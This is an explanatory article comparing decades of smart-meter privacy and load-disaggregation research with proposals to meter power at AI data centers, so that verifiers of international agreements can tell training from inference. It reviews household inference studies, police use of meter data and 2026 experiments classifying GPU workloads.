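# What smart-meter privacy research implies for monitoring the power use of AI facilities

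## Power meters in homes and in AI facilities

A smart meter is an electricity meter that records consumption at short, regular intervals and transmits the readings, usually to the company that supplies the power. Engineers have known since the 1980s that changes in a home's demand can show which appliances are running, and therefore when people wake, cook or go away. Researchers have since worked on improving these inferences and on limiting them with batteries, totals over many homes, random noise or cryptographic proofs.

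Proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence now include similar power meters for the data centers where companies and states build and run AI systems. A *verifier*, the party that checks compliance, would compare the readings with the declarations of the *host*, the state or company whose facility it monitors. The same readings might reveal technical methods that the host wants to keep secret, a problem similar to the resident's. Whether four decades of household research can help depends on how much the two situations have in common.

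### Power, energy and the reading interval

Power, measured in watts, is the rate at which equipment uses energy. Energy is power added up over time, or E = ∫ P(t) dt. A 2-kilowatt kettle that boils for three minutes uses 0.1 kilowatt-hours, as does a 200-watt computer running for half an hour. If a meter reports one energy figure per half hour, that figure alone cannot show which of the two was running. On a graph of readings taken every second, the kettle appears as a tall, narrow block and the computer as a low, flat line.

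The *reading interval* is the time between successive readings, and the *sampling rate* is its inverse. A *power trace* is a series of readings over time from one metering point. Many smart meters record a value every half hour, which is enough for billing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a laboratory probe around the supply cables of a single AI chip and took ten million samples a second, for five seconds at a time. Each recording holds 50 million readings, which a half-hourly meter would take more than 2,800 years to collect.

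Unlike a billing meter, the probe cannot measure total energy. Power is voltage multiplied by current, and the probe senses only changes in current, so it picks up rapid detail but does not respond to a steady flow. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of probe at about 200,000 samples a second. Neither rate is likely in a treaty. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, expect that a meter which inspectors could fit to an existing site and protect from tampering would take something like ten readings a second.

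| Meter | Where it sits | Reading interval | Readings per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-hourly smart meter | Supply to one home | 30 minutes | 48 |
| Treaty meter as Kimpson and colleagues expect it | Rack or facility input | About 0.1 seconds | About 860,000 |
| Probe of Kimpson | Supply cable of one chip | About 5 microseconds | About 17 billion |
| Probe of Gargiulo and Kulp | Supply cables of one chip | 0.1 microseconds | 864 billion |

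### Inside an AI data center

An AI data center is a building full of accelerators, chips that do very large numbers of simple arithmetic operations in parallel. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), such as the NVIDIA H200 measured in both probe experiments. Each server holds several accelerators, each rack holds a stack of servers, and rows of racks fill a hall.

The accelerators do two main kinds of AI work. *Training* adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. The accelerators run the model on some data, work backwards to find how each parameter should change, and update the parameters. *Inference* runs a trained model to produce outputs and skips the last two steps.

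A large training run uses thousands of chips, which have to combine their results before any of them can continue. The chips therefore all compute at high power and then exchange data at lower power, repeating this cycle about once a second. The rate of repetition is the *iteration cadence*. A power trace needs more than two readings per cycle to show a regular cycle. A half-hourly meter would average about 1,800 cycles into each reading, so its readings would not show the cadence.

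Electricity enters at the facility input, passes through transformers and distribution equipment to the racks, and reaches each chip through its server's power supply. A meter can sit anywhere along that path. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, says that a few standard electricity meters may be enough to measure a whole data center, but that precise readings from individual chips may require a redesigned server with a sensor between each chip and its power supply. It adds that one sensor per chip would mean making and installing millions of devices, given that NVIDIA alone was expected to ship 1.5 to 2 million of its H100 chips in 2024, while one per rack would be far cheaper but less precise.

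A *facility meter* sits at the input of a data center, hall or row, outside the computing hardware. It loses precision because its total includes processors, network equipment and perhaps cooling. The verifier has to estimate and subtract the power these use, and each estimate adds error. The power equipment between chip and meter may also smooth out fast changes. Facility and household meters both report a single total for many devices at a modest rate, so in these respects a facility meter is more like a household meter than a laboratory probe.

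### Why verifiers want power data

Some proposed agreements would restrict training above a certain scale and leave inference alone. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) points out that such a rule is enforceable only if somebody can tell training from inference on the monitored hardware. AI chips already report their power draw and temperature, but software under the host's control reads those counters. Gargiulo and Kulp note that a host could invent the figures, or replay those from a permitted job while a hidden one runs. A meter that belongs to the verifier does not depend on the host's software. Because every operation uses energy, a host cannot run a computation without drawing power, though it may be able to disguise the computation.

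The least demanding use of power data is to find undeclared data centers. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) list energy monitoring among the methods a state could use without the other side's consent, for instance with grid data obtained by espionage. They compare it to how economists have checked China's reported growth against its energy consumption. They also note that a state could counter this monitoring by putting the data center inside a power plant.

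A verifier might instead want to know how much computation a known site has done. Wasil and colleagues suggest estimating the number of operations from the site's total energy use, but acknowledge that this coarse measure may catch only large violations. Baker and colleagues develop the idea into what they call compute accounting, in which the verifier estimates all the computing that took place and checks that the declared jobs explain nearly all of it. One version multiplies power at each moment by the number of operations the chips perform per unit of energy, then adds up the results. Another counts chip-hours, the hours in which chips were active, and assumes that the declared jobs ran efficiently. Meters on the power distribution unit feeding each server could supply this count. If the declared jobs should have needed far fewer chip-hours than were counted, the site was probably running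 something else as well.

Both versions share a difficulty: energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the clock speed, all of which the host chooses. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) conclude in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power measurements alone put only a weak limit on hidden computation. Baker and colleagues propose combining power measurements with a second check, in which trusted computers would rerun random pieces of the declared work to confirm that it happened.

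The most ambitious use is to identify the kind of computing from the shape of the power trace. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, find this attractive because it needs so little access. Reading the host's code would expose model weights and designs, which in some futures could be about as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. But they doubt that power monitoring would work against a determined state. A host might make training 20% slower so that it looks like inference, a slowdown they think the relevant states could accept. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute (2026)*, a taxonomy from April of that year, adds that power alone does not distinguish AI training from other heavy computing such as climate simulation. It also reports that no false-positive rates had been published, though experiments on single GPUs have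 since begun to provide them.

Scher and Thiergart propose a fix in which inspectors get temporary access to the code and record the chips' power draw while confirming that the chips are doing permitted work. Afterwards, inspectors would monitor only the power, and return if it deviated from the recorded baseline. The host would then have to match that baseline, which is harder than just not looking like training. Scher and Thiergart estimate that development would take under two years, but they do not know how stable such baselines would be, or how inspectors could be sure that the code they were shown was the code running on the chips. Baker and colleagues consider a general classification of work as "training" or "inference" too coarse to complete any of their verification goals, and count it only as a supplement. They see more promise in matching each declared job to its expected *signature*,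 the pattern in a power trace that is characteristic of one kind of work.

A verifier can also use power readings to confirm that a facility is off. This is technically the easiest case, provided the verifier knows about any backup generators, but keeping a facility off is also the most expensive case for the host.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements. Five include power monitoring as a way to find hidden facilities, and four include verification devices outside the chips at declared facilities.

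As of late November 2026, no international agreement in force appears to require power metering at AI facilities. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In mid-November, VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) described the notification mechanism as not yet operational. The ten-country accord in that headline concerns supply chain security. At their November meeting, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Neither government has explained how that would work in practice, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans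 in charge of military AI* (2026). Nothing in these press reports suggests that the agreements involve power meters, though the reports could omit a technical annex or a confidential term.

### The parties and their interests

A utility wants meter readings so that it can bill each customer and balance supply and demand on the grid. Neither task requires it to know who is cooking or whether anybody is home. Residents would like to keep such details private, and in principle both sides can have what they want. Some residents tamper with the meter to steal electricity, but a resident who only disguises the household's routine has broken no rule.

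The verifier's whole purpose, by contrast, is to work out what happens behind the meter. But the host has legitimate secrets, and Baker and colleagues say that verification must protect models, data and code from theft. The concern has some basis, since Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that recovered the architecture of neural networks, and in some cases their weights, from physical emissions. Much of that work relied on electromagnetic signals from individual chips, so it does not show that a facility meter that samples slowly would leak as much.

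The host may also be violating the agreement, which complicates its wish for privacy. A host that evens out its power draw to protect a new training method could produce the same trace as one that does so to hide a forbidden run, and the verifier has no reason to trust either host's explanation.

Each side also distrusts the meter itself. The verifier fears forged readings, hidden cables and unmetered generators, while the host fears that a sensor supplied by a rival state could be used for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest using a single simple design that both sides vet, and letting the host scan the devices and take apart a random sample. Inspectors could read the logs on site under the host's supervision, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Baker and colleagues also describe a "trusted cluster" for heavier analysis, a set of computers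 that the verifier supplies and secures while the host controls what information leaves the room. The verifier would learn the agreed answer without taking the raw readings away. They call these measures challenging, and expect hosts to be able to get around off-chip monitoring until research progresses substantially.

### When a household result carries over

A result from household research should carry over to AI facilities only if the structure of the signal, the thing kept secret, and who is trusted with the meter all match. This fairly strict test is an inference from the two literatures together, and neither states it. If one of the three differs, the technique may still be useful in an altered form, but the household results are no longer evidence that it works.

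Smart-meter methods depend on how the electrical load is structured, though this assumption is often unstated. A home contains a few dozen dissimilar appliances that people switch on and off more or less independently, while an AI facility contains thousands of nearly identical chips whose power use rises and falls together during a large training run. A method that recognizes a refrigerator by its distinctive steps in power use, or one that relies on different loads to obscure each other, may not work in such a facility.

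Residents and hosts also want to hide different things. A resident mostly wants to hide activity itself, such as when they are home, when they sleep and what their habits are. A host cannot claim that much privacy, because the agreement entitles the verifier to learn whether the facility's activity is permitted or forbidden. The host can reasonably ask to keep its training methods secret, but not the fact that it is training. A technique that protects residents by making all activity look alike would therefore defeat the purpose of a treaty meter.

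Household schemes commonly assume that the meter's readings are genuine and focus on what the utility does with the data. In some, equipment on the customer's side processes the readings before anyone else receives them. Under a treaty, that equipment would belong to the host, the party under suspicion. The arrangement could work only if the verifier could independently check the processing without exposing what the host is entitled to hide.

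## Inferring appliance use and household activity from one meter

Load disaggregation means working out what individual devices drew from a single total reading. Engineers also call it non-intrusive load monitoring (NILM), because nobody has to enter the building and attach a sensor to each appliance. George Hart, an engineer then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the method in the 1980s to help utilities learn how much electricity went into refrigerators, heaters and other appliances, not for surveillance. The usual way to find out was to wire a sensor at each appliance to a central recorder. *Nonintrusive Appliance Load Monitoring* describes Hart's monitor as the opposite arrangement, with simple hardware and complex software. It plugs into the ordinary billing meter's socket, outside the home.

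### The additive model

The power that separate appliances draw adds up at the meter. Klemenjak and Goldsborough (2016), in *Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring*, write the total for a home with N simple appliances as

P_total(t) = a₁(t)·P₁(t) + a₂(t)·P₂(t) + … + a_N(t)·P_N(t) + e(t)

Pᵢ(t) is the power that appliance i draws when it is running, and its state aᵢ(t) is 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. The error e(t) covers measurement noise and any appliance missing from the list. The meter measures only the left-hand side. Disaggregation means recovering the appliances' states from that measurement and, if there is no list of appliances, their power draws too.

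One could try every combination of appliance states and keep the one whose total power is closest to the meter reading. Twenty on/off appliances have about a million combinations, which a computer can check, but the answers are unstable. Suppose a home has a 250-watt refrigerator, a 1,000-watt toaster and a 1,200-watt vacuum cleaner. A reading of 1,225 watts is equally close to the vacuum cleaner alone and to the refrigerator and toaster together. A few watts of noise could switch the estimate from one to the other, as if three appliances had switched at the same moment.

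Hart's remedy was to assume that very few appliances change state within a short enough interval, which he called the switch continuity principle. An analyst can then study changes in the total power rather than its level, because each change probably comes from a single appliance. The meter has to take readings often enough to record a steady period between switching events. The principle is reasonable for a home, where people operate appliances one or two at a time, but it would fail for a synchronized training run, where the chips all change power at once.

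### Hart's method, step by step

The method Klemenjak and Goldsborough describe starts by measuring voltage, real power and reactive power once per second. Real power, in watts, is what an appliance turns into heat, light or motion. Reactive power, in volt-amperes reactive (var), describes energy that flows back and forth between the appliance and the grid during each cycle of the alternating current. A plain heating element has almost no reactive power, while a motor has a lot, so measuring both kinds of power distinguishes appliances that can't be told apart by real power alone.

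The software first corrects for voltage. A heating element's power rises with the square of the voltage, so a 5% rise in voltage adds about 10% to its draw even if nobody has changed its setting. The software then looks for edges, the sudden steps between one steady power level and the next, and records the time and size of each. It plots every edge as a point, with the change in real power on one axis and the change in reactive power on the other. Edges from the same appliance land close together and form a cluster. Each cluster of increases should have a matching cluster of decreases, and the software pairs the two to make an on/off model of one appliance. It can then track when that appliance runs and add up its energy. Finally, the software identifies the appliance, and Hart recommends doing this with statistical methods that pick the most probable match.

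This example covers one hour in a home with a refrigerator, a kettle and a small electric heater. The refrigerator draws 250 watts and 200 var, which are example values from Hart. The other numbers are invented. The kettle and the heater each draw 2,000 watts, and there is a constant background load of 100 watts.

| Time | Change in real power | Change in reactive power | Actual event |
|---|---|---|---|
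| 07:00 | +250 W | +200 var | Refrigerator on |
| 07:04 | +2,000 W | 0 | Kettle on |
| 07:07 | −2,000 W | 0 | Kettle off |
| 07:10 | +2,000 W | 0 | Heater on |
| 07:12 | −250 W | −200 var | Refrigerator off |
| 07:20 | +2,000 W | 0 | Kettle on |
| 07:23 | −2,000 W | 0 | Kettle off |
| 07:50 | −2,000 W | 0 | Heater off |

The analyst sees every column except the last. The refrigerator is easy to identify because its two edges form their own cluster. It ran for 12 minutes and used 0.05 kilowatt-hours, and the heater switching on mid-cycle makes no difference.

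The other six edges must come from two 2,000-watt appliances, because a second increase arrives at 07:20, before the first appliance has switched off. The software might conclude that there is only one, since all six edges fall into one cluster. It is also unclear which appliance switched off at 07:23. One may have run from 07:10 to 07:50 and the other from 07:20 to 07:23, or one from 07:10 to 07:23 and the other from 07:20 to 07:50. Both possibilities add up to 43 minutes at 2,000 watts, so the energy total can't be used to tell them apart.

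Other evidence might help decide between the accounts. If the heater contains a fan, its motor adds some reactive power, which separates its edges from the kettle's. A meter that samples thousands of times a second can also record the moment of switching, which Klemenjak and Goldsborough call a transient-state signature. A computer, for example, draws a distinctive surge at switch-on while its capacitors charge. But they note that almost no household meters sample this fast. Without such a meter, the best clue is duration. A kettle runs for about three minutes, as this one already did at 07:04, which favors the first account.

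Hart extended the method to the many appliances with more than two states by using finite-state machines, which are diagrams of the power levels an appliance can occupy and the steps between them. A three-way lamp has four states, including off. Hart's instrument identified six for a frost-free refrigerator with an interior lamp, three with the lamp off and the door closed and three with the lamp on. The defrosting stage stands out because it uses a heater while the motor is off, so real power is high and reactive power is zero. Appliances with continuously variable power, such as light dimmers and variable-speed tools, remain difficult because they produce no steps to detect.

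Devlin and Hayes (2019), in *Non-intrusive load monitoring and classification of activities of daily living*, built a more recent edge detector for ordinary smart meters. The user supplies each appliance's average power and its shortest and longest plausible running time. The detector starts with a threshold of 1 kilowatt, so it misses lamps and most electronics. It compares each reading with the one two places earlier, because an appliance may still be switching on when the meter takes the reading in between. If a second appliance switches within those two steps, the detector can miss the appliance it is looking for. Devlin and Hayes accepted this because it happened rarely in their data.

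### Markov models and neural networks

Hart's method infers events one edge at a time, whereas a hidden Markov model is used to find the most probable sequence of appliance states over the whole trace. The states are hidden, and the power readings are evidence about them. The model specifies how likely an appliance is to change state between readings and how likely each power reading is in each state.

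In the example above, if the kettle has a one-in-three chance of switching off in any minute and the heater a one-in-forty chance, they run for an average of 3 and 40 minutes. The history in which the heater ran for 40 minutes and the kettle for 3 is then about 45 times as probable as the next most probable one, in which the heater ran for 30 minutes and the kettle for 13. Both histories fit the power readings equally well, so the difference in probability comes entirely from the running times.

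Modeling a whole home requires a factorial hidden Markov model, which uses one such chain for each appliance and treats the home's total power use as their combined output. Devlin and Hayes see two drawbacks. The model has to include every appliance in the home, which may be impractical. It is also better suited to signals such as speech, where each state lasts for a fairly constant time, than to appliances, whose running times can vary by several orders of magnitude from one use to the next.

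Neural networks avoid some of this hand-built structure. A network trained on many examples of a household's total power, paired with the true draw of one appliance, learns which features of the total matter. A sequence-to-sequence network takes a stretch of total readings and estimates the appliance's power throughout that stretch, while a sequence-to-point network estimates it only at the midpoint. Devlin and Hayes combined edge detection with neural networks. Their edge detector finds stretches of the trace that might contain an appliance, and a separate network for each appliance checks whether the shape matches.

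Reinhardt and Klemenjak (2020), in *Device-Free User Activity Detection using Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring*, compared six methods for detecting whole activities, such as making breakfast, which can involve a bread cutter, a toaster, a stove and a coffee maker or kettle. They had to simulate the data because no public dataset combined household totals, appliance readings and a record of what people were doing. They simulated 180 days in a home with one resident, with a reading every ten seconds, and used 144 days for training and 36 for testing. They scored each method with F1, which has a maximum of 1 and equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts correct detections, FP false alarms and FN misses.

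| Activity | Hart's edge detection | Factorial hidden Markov model | Sequence-to-point network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerator running | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Dishwasher running | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Making breakfast | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Vacuuming | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| Watching television | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The networks' advantage is large, but the test probably exaggerates it. Reinhardt and Klemenjak trained every method to treat an activity as if it were one appliance. An activity such as breakfast has no fixed power level, which puts a method that depends on fixed steps in power at a disadvantage. Hart's method did nearly as well as the networks on the refrigerator, the kind of load he designed it for. The networks rarely detected low-power devices, such as a radio, or very short bursts of use, such as a bread cutter's.

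A more serious limitation is that the training days and the test days came from the same home. A utility or a thief who wants to analyze a stranger's trace has no labeled examples from that address. Devlin and Hayes say that methods which match edges against stored templates are very hard to transfer to unseen homes, because they require the number, type and power rating of the appliances there. They describe deep learning as more promising on unseen homes, but call the early results preliminary. Klemenjak and Goldsborough found that researchers do not agree on how to measure accuracy, so comparing published scores does not settle how well these methods work on unseen homes. A treaty verifier might be better placed than a utility or a thief, because the baseline recordings that Scher and Thiergart propose would supply labeled examples from the monitored site.

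### From appliances to people

In *Private Memoirs of a Smart Meter*, Molina-Markham, Shenoy and colleagues (2010) tried to infer what people in a household were doing, not just which appliances ran, without using a library of appliance signatures. They installed monitors at the main circuit breakers of three homes and logged total power every second for two months. A standard clustering program divided each trace into segments and gave similar segments the same label, with no information about what any segment represented. The researchers then added details to each segment, such as its duration and the size of the power step at its start.

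Molina-Markham and colleagues next filtered out the loads of appliances that run by themselves. They identified these loads by learning which patterns continued during periods of low power use, when probably nobody was home. In one home, the loads were a dehumidifier that ran for two hours in every four and an air recirculator that ran for 20 minutes in every hour. Most of the remaining activity came from people. Residents recorded their use of switches and appliances in a diary for at least three days, and the researchers used the diaries to match the labels to events. In one breakfast trace, the clustering separated the stove, the coffee maker, the toaster and two computer screens.

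From such traces, Molina-Markham and colleagues could mark when one home was occupied over a month, and they argue that sleeping and eating routines are visible too. They also list private questions that someone might answer from meter data, with the reading interval they believe each requires. Hourly or minute-by-minute readings might show whether someone on sick leave was at home, while learning whether breakfast was hot or cold would require readings every second. They chose these intervals by informed judgment rather than measurement. They call their detection highly accurate but give no error rate. Their data, from three homes and a few days of diaries, show that the inference is possible but not how often it would be wrong.

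*Inferring Personal Information from Demand-Response Systems* (Lisovich, Mulligan and Wicker, 2010) raises the same concern about utilities and the other companies that were starting to handle detailed consumption data. An earlier draft by Lisovich and Wicker, *Privacy Concerns in Upcoming Residential and Commercial Demand-Response Systems*, describes an experiment whose results could be checked more reliably. They monitored a student residence with three occupants for about two weeks, recording power to the nearest watt every 1 or 15 seconds. Cameras filmed the shared areas, and one resident used the video to log who arrived, slept, cooked or switched something on. The software had to estimate from power data alone whether anyone was home, how many people were there, when they slept and which appliances they used.

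Lisovich and Wicker planned to count an event as missed if it appeared in the camera log but the power analysis found nothing within a set number of seconds, and as a false detection if the power analysis found an event but the camera log showed nothing within that time. In the draft, they claim a high degree of accuracy but give no figures to support it. The draft is more useful on the limits of power data, which cannot show who turned on the living room light when several people arrive together, or detect a person who walks through the home without using anything.

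Occupancy is easier to infer than individual activities because the analyst does not need to identify any appliance. An occupied home tends to use more power, and its use tends to vary more. *Occupancy Detection from Electricity Consumption Data* (Kleiminger and colleagues, 2013) reports that standard classifiers were right more than 80% of the time, based on readings and true occupancy collected from five households over about eight months. That accuracy should be compared with how often the homes were occupied, because if a home is occupied 75% of the time, a program that always answers "occupied" is right 75% of the time without using the meter data.

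A smart meter's trace can reveal what someone is watching on television. On many sets the power draw follows the brightness of the picture, so a film produces its own sequence of rises and falls. In *Multimedia Content Identification Through Smart Meter Power Usage Profiles*, Greveler, Justus and Löhr (2012) predicted that sequence from the film and looked for it in the trace of a meter that took a reading every two seconds. A few minutes of viewing could be enough to identify the content, provided that the television was suitable, the film was in the library they searched and other appliances did not interfere much. Edge detection would miss this information because the television stays on the whole time.

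In *Identifying the time profile of everyday activities in the home*, Wilson, Stankovic and colleagues tried to produce hourly profiles of ten activities in two British homes. They interviewed the residents, filmed how they used technology, and mapped each activity to the devices that might indicate it. They also added plug monitors and environmental sensors to the smart meter. Even so, they could reliably infer washing, laundry and watching television, but were uncertain about cleaning, socializing and working. A conversation in the kitchen, for example, may leave no trace because it needs no device of its own. A utility with only the meter would presumably do worse.

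### What longer reading intervals remove

Reading the meter less often is the simplest protection. Eibl and Engel (2015), in *Influence of Data Granularity on Smart Meter Privacy*, tested how much this hinders edge detection, the usual first step of disaggregation. They had raised the question in an earlier conference paper, *Influence of data granularity on nonintrusive appliance load monitoring*, because nobody had studied the effect systematically. They found that detection declines once the interval between readings exceeds half the time an appliance stays on. *Review of Smart Meter Data Analytics* (2018) calls the decline beyond that point dramatic.

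A plausible reason for the factor of one half is that an appliance can switch on at any point within a reading interval. If it runs for at least twice the length of an interval, at least one interval falls entirely within its running time, and the reading for that interval includes its full power. If it runs for less time, every reading may mix time on with time off, so the readings don't show the full size of the step in power.

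In the example, the rule gives limits of 90 seconds for the kettle, 6 minutes for the refrigerator and 20 minutes for the heater. With 15-minute readings, the interval from 07:30 to 07:45 falls entirely within the heater's run, so its average of 2,100 watts is the heater plus the background. Half-hourly readings reduce the eight edges to two numbers, 0.97 and 0.72 kilowatt-hours, a pair that many different mornings would have produced.

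The rule considers one appliance at a time, but appliances that overlap can become hard to tell apart at shorter intervals than it suggests. When Molina-Markham and colleagues redrew their breakfast trace with one reading every 30 seconds, it revealed little about the separate devices, though some of them may well have run for longer than a minute. But appliances that run for hours show up even at long intervals. *Detecting swimming pools in 15 minute load data* addresses one such case, since pool pumps often run for much of the day.

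Inferences that don't depend on edges hold up better when readings are averaged over half an hour. The averages hide the use of a kettle, but they still show when consumption rises in the morning, how far it falls at night, and whether weekdays differ from weekends. In *Revealing Household Characteristics from Smart Meter Data*, Beckel, Sadamori and colleagues (2014) used half-hourly readings from 4,232 Irish households over a year and a half. They calculated features such as average consumption and the ratio of consumption between different parts of the day, and trained classifiers on households whose survey answers were known. The classifiers estimated characteristics of the residents, the dwelling and its appliances, with accuracy above 70% for many characteristics and above 80% for some.

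As with occupancy, how informative 70% is depends on how common each answer is. The result is still a stronger warning than the one from three homes, because it comes from thousands of households at an interval that utilities use. Britain's statistics office saw a possible benefit in the same inference and commissioned a feasibility study from the University of Southampton (2014) on whether such data could identify features of interest to official statistics, such as the presence of retired occupants. *Predicting Socio-Demographic Characteristics from Load Profiles with Varying Time Granularities* (Radovanovic, Schirl and colleagues, 2025) examines how the choice among coarse intervals affects this kind of identification.

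| Reading interval | What analysts inferred or expect to infer | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 seconds | Separate kitchen appliances (Molina-Markham and colleagues); television content (Greveler and colleagues) | Few homes, or little interference from other devices |
| 10 seconds | Dishwashing, vacuuming and cooking (Reinhardt and Klemenjak) | One simulated home, also used for training |
| 15 minutes | Appliances that run for more than about half an hour, by the rule of Eibl and Engel | Short runs blur together |
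| 30 minutes to 1 hour | Occupancy (Devlin and Hayes); household characteristics (Beckel and colleagues) | Accuracy depends on how common each answer is |

How often a utility receives meter readings usually depends on policy rather than hardware. Devlin and Hayes say that meters typically transmit a reading every 15 or 30 minutes, but that most can record every 1 to 10 seconds and make those readings available through a separate device in the home. Under British specifications, Wilson and colleagues explain, suppliers collect half-hourly electricity readings, while residents can see their own every ten seconds. A change in the rules, or access to the home network, could therefore expose much more without anyone replacing the meter. Giaconi, Gündüz and Poor (2020) point out in *Smart Meter Data Privacy* that detailed, frequent readings allow more efficient management of the grid, so longer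 intervals sacrifice some of that benefit.

At an AI facility, half-hourly readings would likewise hide the iteration cadence but could still show when a job lasting several weeks began and ended, and roughly how much energy it used. The longer interval would therefore help a host a good deal in protecting technical details, but much less in concealing that a large job existed. This is an inference from household results, not from measurements at data centers.

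### Searching meter data for cannabis growers

Police have used electricity records to look for prohibited activity without needing to disaggregate them. Growing cannabis indoors takes powerful lamps, often on a regular schedule, so it can greatly increase a home's consumption. Lisovich and Wicker recount a 2007 report by the television station KXAN that police in Austin, Texas, had an agreement giving them access to the city utility's records without a search warrant, which they used to screen customers for possible drug production. The American Civil Liberties Union complained, while the police and the utility said the practice complied with state and federal law.

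Lisovich and Wicker compare this with *Kyllo v. United States*, a 2001 case in which the US Supreme Court held that using a thermal imager to detect heat lamps inside a home was a search under the Fourth Amendment. The situations are only partly alike, because police pointed the imager at the home themselves, whereas a utility already holds its customers' readings for billing. The legal dispute is therefore largely about whether the utility may hand over those readings.

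The Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD) in California worked with police for more than a decade, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that represented people challenging the utility's data sharing. Police asked about whole ZIP codes, and SMUD searched its database of about 650,000 customers for homes with high monthly use. Its analysts also examined hourly readings for patterns they associated with growing cannabis. The Foundation says SMUD passed on more than 33,000 tips.

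High consumption has many innocent causes, including electric heating, a large family, medical equipment and an electric car. Alfonso Nguyen, one of the people who brought the case, said that sheriff's deputies came to his home and falsely accused him of growing cannabis. His account shows that false suspicion occurred, but not how often. The number of tips does not give the rate either, because it does not separate growers from everyone else.

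Such errors would probably be common in a search of this size. For example, if one in a thousand of the 650,000 customers grew cannabis, and the screening caught all 650 of them while flagging only 1% of the others, it would also flag about 6,500 innocent homes, so roughly ten of every eleven tips would be wrong. Hourly readings might reduce the false alarms by showing whether the load follows a lamp schedule, but a pool pump or car charger on a timer can look much the same.

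In late 2025 the Sacramento County Superior Court ruled against the program. California law bars utilities from disclosing customers' usage data, with narrow exceptions, including one for ongoing investigations. The court held that regular requests for the data of everyone in a ZIP code, with no report or other evidence of a particular crime, did not amount to an ongoing investigation.

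## Inferring AI workloads from power readings

A verifier would look for undeclared training much as the Sacramento analysts looked for cannabis growers by their daily lamp schedules. The verifier would look for a cycle in power use that repeats about once a second, the main sign of training that researchers expect a facility meter to record.

Four studies from 2026 tested how reliably power readings, or closely related signals, reveal AI training. Three used measurements from real chips, while the fourth, the only one to consider a facility-scale meter, used simulated power traces.

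| Study | Signal | Data | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Supply current of one chip, 10 million samples a second | 930 recordings of undisguised work on one H200 | 97% accuracy on unseen models |
| *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* | Nine on-chip counters, one reading a second | 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU | 98.2% accuracy |
| Kimpson | Supply current of one chip, about 200,000 samples a second | 23.4 hours on one H200 | At least 99.9% of training windows flagged |
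| Kimpson and colleagues | Facility power, 20 readings a second | Simulated five-minute traces | At least 96% of undisguised runs detected, with 1% false alarms |

### Why training leaves a rhythm

Because the chips in a training run compute and exchange results in step, their power use rises and falls together. Kimpson and colleagues take their figures for this cycle from a model that Ko and Zhu published in 2025 to study how AI data centers disturb the power grid. In that model, computing takes 55 to 80% of each iteration, and power drops by about 30% during the exchange. If the chips in a run drew 50 megawatts while computing, their total would fall to about 35 megawatts and return to 50 roughly once a second. The cycle repeats between 0.5 and 1.5 times a second (hertz), depending on the size of the AI model, the hardware and how the host divides the work among the chips.

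A spectrum shows how much of a trace's variation occurs at each frequency. A perfectly regular cycle appears as a thin line at the iteration cadence, with fainter lines at multiples of it. Real iterations differ slightly in length, which widens the line. With the model's assumed variation of about 10%, the line is about 0.06 hertz wide for a run that repeats once a second, which is still narrow compared with the range of possible cadences.

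The line's frequency also changes over time. Each iteration ends only when the slowest chip finishes, so an overheating chip or a congested network link can slow the whole run by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. A detector built for a fixed frequency will lose the line when this happens.

Inference has no comparable shared rhythm. A server generates text in steps for a batch of users, but it adds new requests and drops finished ones at every step, so the steps keep changing. New prompts arrive at irregular times, and each causes a short burst of power use. Ko and Zhu did not model inference, so Kimpson and colleagues built their own model of these effects and made it deliberately noisy. In the relevant frequency band, power fluctuates more in their simulated inference than in training, but the fluctuations spread across the band instead of concentrating at one frequency.

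### Telling training from inference on real chips

This research follows earlier work in ordinary computing centers. Kimpson cites studies from 2020, 2021 and 2024 that identified jobs on supercomputers from their power signatures. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari cite other work that used processors' performance counters to look for covert cryptocurrency mining.

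Gargiulo and Kulp ran 17 openly available language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, on a single chip. They recorded each model ten times during inference and ten times in each of three kinds of training. They also made 250 recordings of 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip. Their software reduced each five-second recording to 30 features. Most of these describe the recording's spectrum, and none depends on its overall height. A random forest, which is a collection of decision trees that vote, then classified each recording as AI or non-AI work, and a second forest classified the AI work as training or inference.

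Gargiulo and Kulp trained the forests on some of the models and tested them on the others. The forests scored 97%, which is strong because a program that always answered "training" would have scored only 55%.

Communication between chips can't explain this success, because the test used a single chip. Training stood out mainly through the optimizer update, when the chip writes new values for the model's parameters. Memory speed probably limits this step, so the arithmetic circuits have less to do and power dips briefly. By design, every training recording contained at least one complete update, so the 97% figure doesn't apply to recordings without one.

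Most of the useful variation in the probe's readings lay below about 20,000 hertz, and keeping only one sample in 256 barely affected the accuracy. But that still leaves about 39,000 samples a second, thousands of times more than a treaty meter is likely to take. The probe also responds poorly below 34 hertz, so it cannot directly measure a change that repeats once a second. The experiment shows that training and inference draw power differently on one chip, but not whether a facility meter could detect the difference.

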